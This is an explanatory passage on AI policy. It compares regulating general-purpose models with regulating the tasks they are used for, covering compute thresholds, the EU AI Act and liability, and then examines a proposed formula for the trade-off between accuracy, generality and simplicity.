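Lawmakers can regulate a model itself or the jobs people use it for. Wang and colleagues argue that regulating the jobs usually works better, and that general-purpose models make the choice matter much more.

Many task-specific systems help organisations make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, lend to or accept as a tenant. These uses raise similar concerns about discrimination, privacy and the right to an explanation, so one law can cover many of them. Colorado passed such a law in 2024. General-purpose models can make the same decisions, but people also use them to write children's stories, legal documents and computer programs, which raise quite different concerns. A single rule covering all these uses can't address most of the risks specific to each.

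Wang and colleagues describe bills that mix up the two kinds of system. One in New Mexico covers AI that generates content but requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That requirement makes sense for a credit model with 20 known inputs but very little sense for a chatbot. A New York bill defines AI by the predictions, recommendations and decisions it makes, but the bill's rules against stealing model weights are clearly meant for generative models.

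The European Union's AI Act has separate obligations for companies that provide general-purpose models. It defines these as models that show "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, however the company puts them on the market. A model that could write essays would therefore still be general-purpose if its maker sold it only for reading postcodes, while the digit reader would not be, even though it does the same job for the postal service.

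The definition applies to individual models. A collection like Drexler's, with a thousand narrow networks, might do as wide a range of tasks as one general-purpose model, yet none of the networks would meet the definition alone. Rules about particular uses could still apply to each one.

Legislators who want to regulate general-purpose models directly often rely on something they can measure, such as the number of operations used in training. One threshold that Wang and colleagues mention is 10²⁶. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each example, so 20 passes through the digit reader's 60,000 images take about

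6 × 79,510 × 60,000 × 20 ≈ 6 × 10¹¹

operations, more than 100 trillion times below the threshold. That seems reasonable for a digit reader, but a small network that ranks molecules by toxicity could also fall far below it and still be useful to a poisoner. In the other direction, Wang and colleagues note that a computing threshold could catch harmless climate models.

Companies may also change their methods to avoid a rule about technology. European law strictly regulates crops altered with recombinant DNA, so some seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues write that the resulting crops may be at least as risky.

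They would still allow rules based on a model's technical properties when rules about its use are impractical, the harm is severe and plausibly caused by the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Their main example for general-purpose models is help with biological weapons, because waiting until someone causes the harm could be disastrous. Even there, they recommend looking at every step an attacker must take, including obtaining laboratory equipment and materials that governments can control.

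Responsibility is also easier to assign for a task-specific system. Its developer usually knows how the customer will use it, and often builds it with them. The maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee most uses, and other companies may fine-tune the model and build it into their own products. Under the EU AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose can take on the legal duties of a provider. Courts may still find it hard to decide who caused an error, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that produced the original behaviour. In a system of separate networks, courts could at least examine the input and output of each one.

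### Has anyone measured the trade-off?

The idea that people must give up some accuracy to gain generality comes from outside AI. Hasan and colleagues trace it to ecology and social psychology, where Levins in 1966 and Thorngate in 1976 argued that a model or theory can't have every desirable property at once. Hasan and colleagues apply this argument to generality, accuracy and simplicity in AI.

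Hasan and colleagues give the example of BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters trained largely on financial documents. It was more accurate than GPT-3 on financial tasks and less capable at other things, which is consistent with a trade-off between accuracy and generality. GPT-4 then beat it on financial tasks and was also far more general. They attribute this to a loss of simplicity, since GPT-4 was a much more complex system, although people could use it by typing a question.

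They express the relationship as

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

where S is simplicity, A is accuracy, G is generality, and α and β are positive constants that set the shape of the curve. Take α = 2 and β = 1. At a simplicity of 0.5, a model with a generality of 0.1 has an accuracy of 0.7, because 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.5. Raising its generality to 0.5 lowers its accuracy to 0.5. A model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a generality of 0.6 would beat the first model on both, but its simplicity would be zero.

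Hasan and colleagues drew their curves from this formula, not from test results, so the curves illustrate the trade-off without providing evidence for it. For any positive α and β, accuracy in the formula falls as generality rises if simplicity is fixed. If a new model is better on both, the formula implies that it must be less simple. Showing that the formula is wrong would require a separate measure of simplicity, which is difficult because the paper's definition covers the effort of using a model, the model's complexity, and the work of building and running everything around it.

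A system that is simple to use can require a lot of hidden work. Hasan and colleagues report that Bank of America's virtual assistant Erica, which offers its 42 million clients a simple conversation, has needed more than 50,000 updates. A postal service that reads postcodes with a prompted general-purpose model has less to build than one that trains a digit reader, but only because another company maintains a far more complicated system. If that company changes the model, the postal service has to test it again.

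To measure the trade-off, researchers could fix a network's size and training compute, then train versions of it on one task, ten tasks, 100 tasks and so on. They would test every version on the original task, with both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Google's translation network was a partial version of this experiment, and it lost little accuracy by covering 12 language pairs. In the parity experiment, accuracy on the hardest task rose as the network was trained on more tasks. Adding tasks may therefore raise accuracy on one task and lower it on another.
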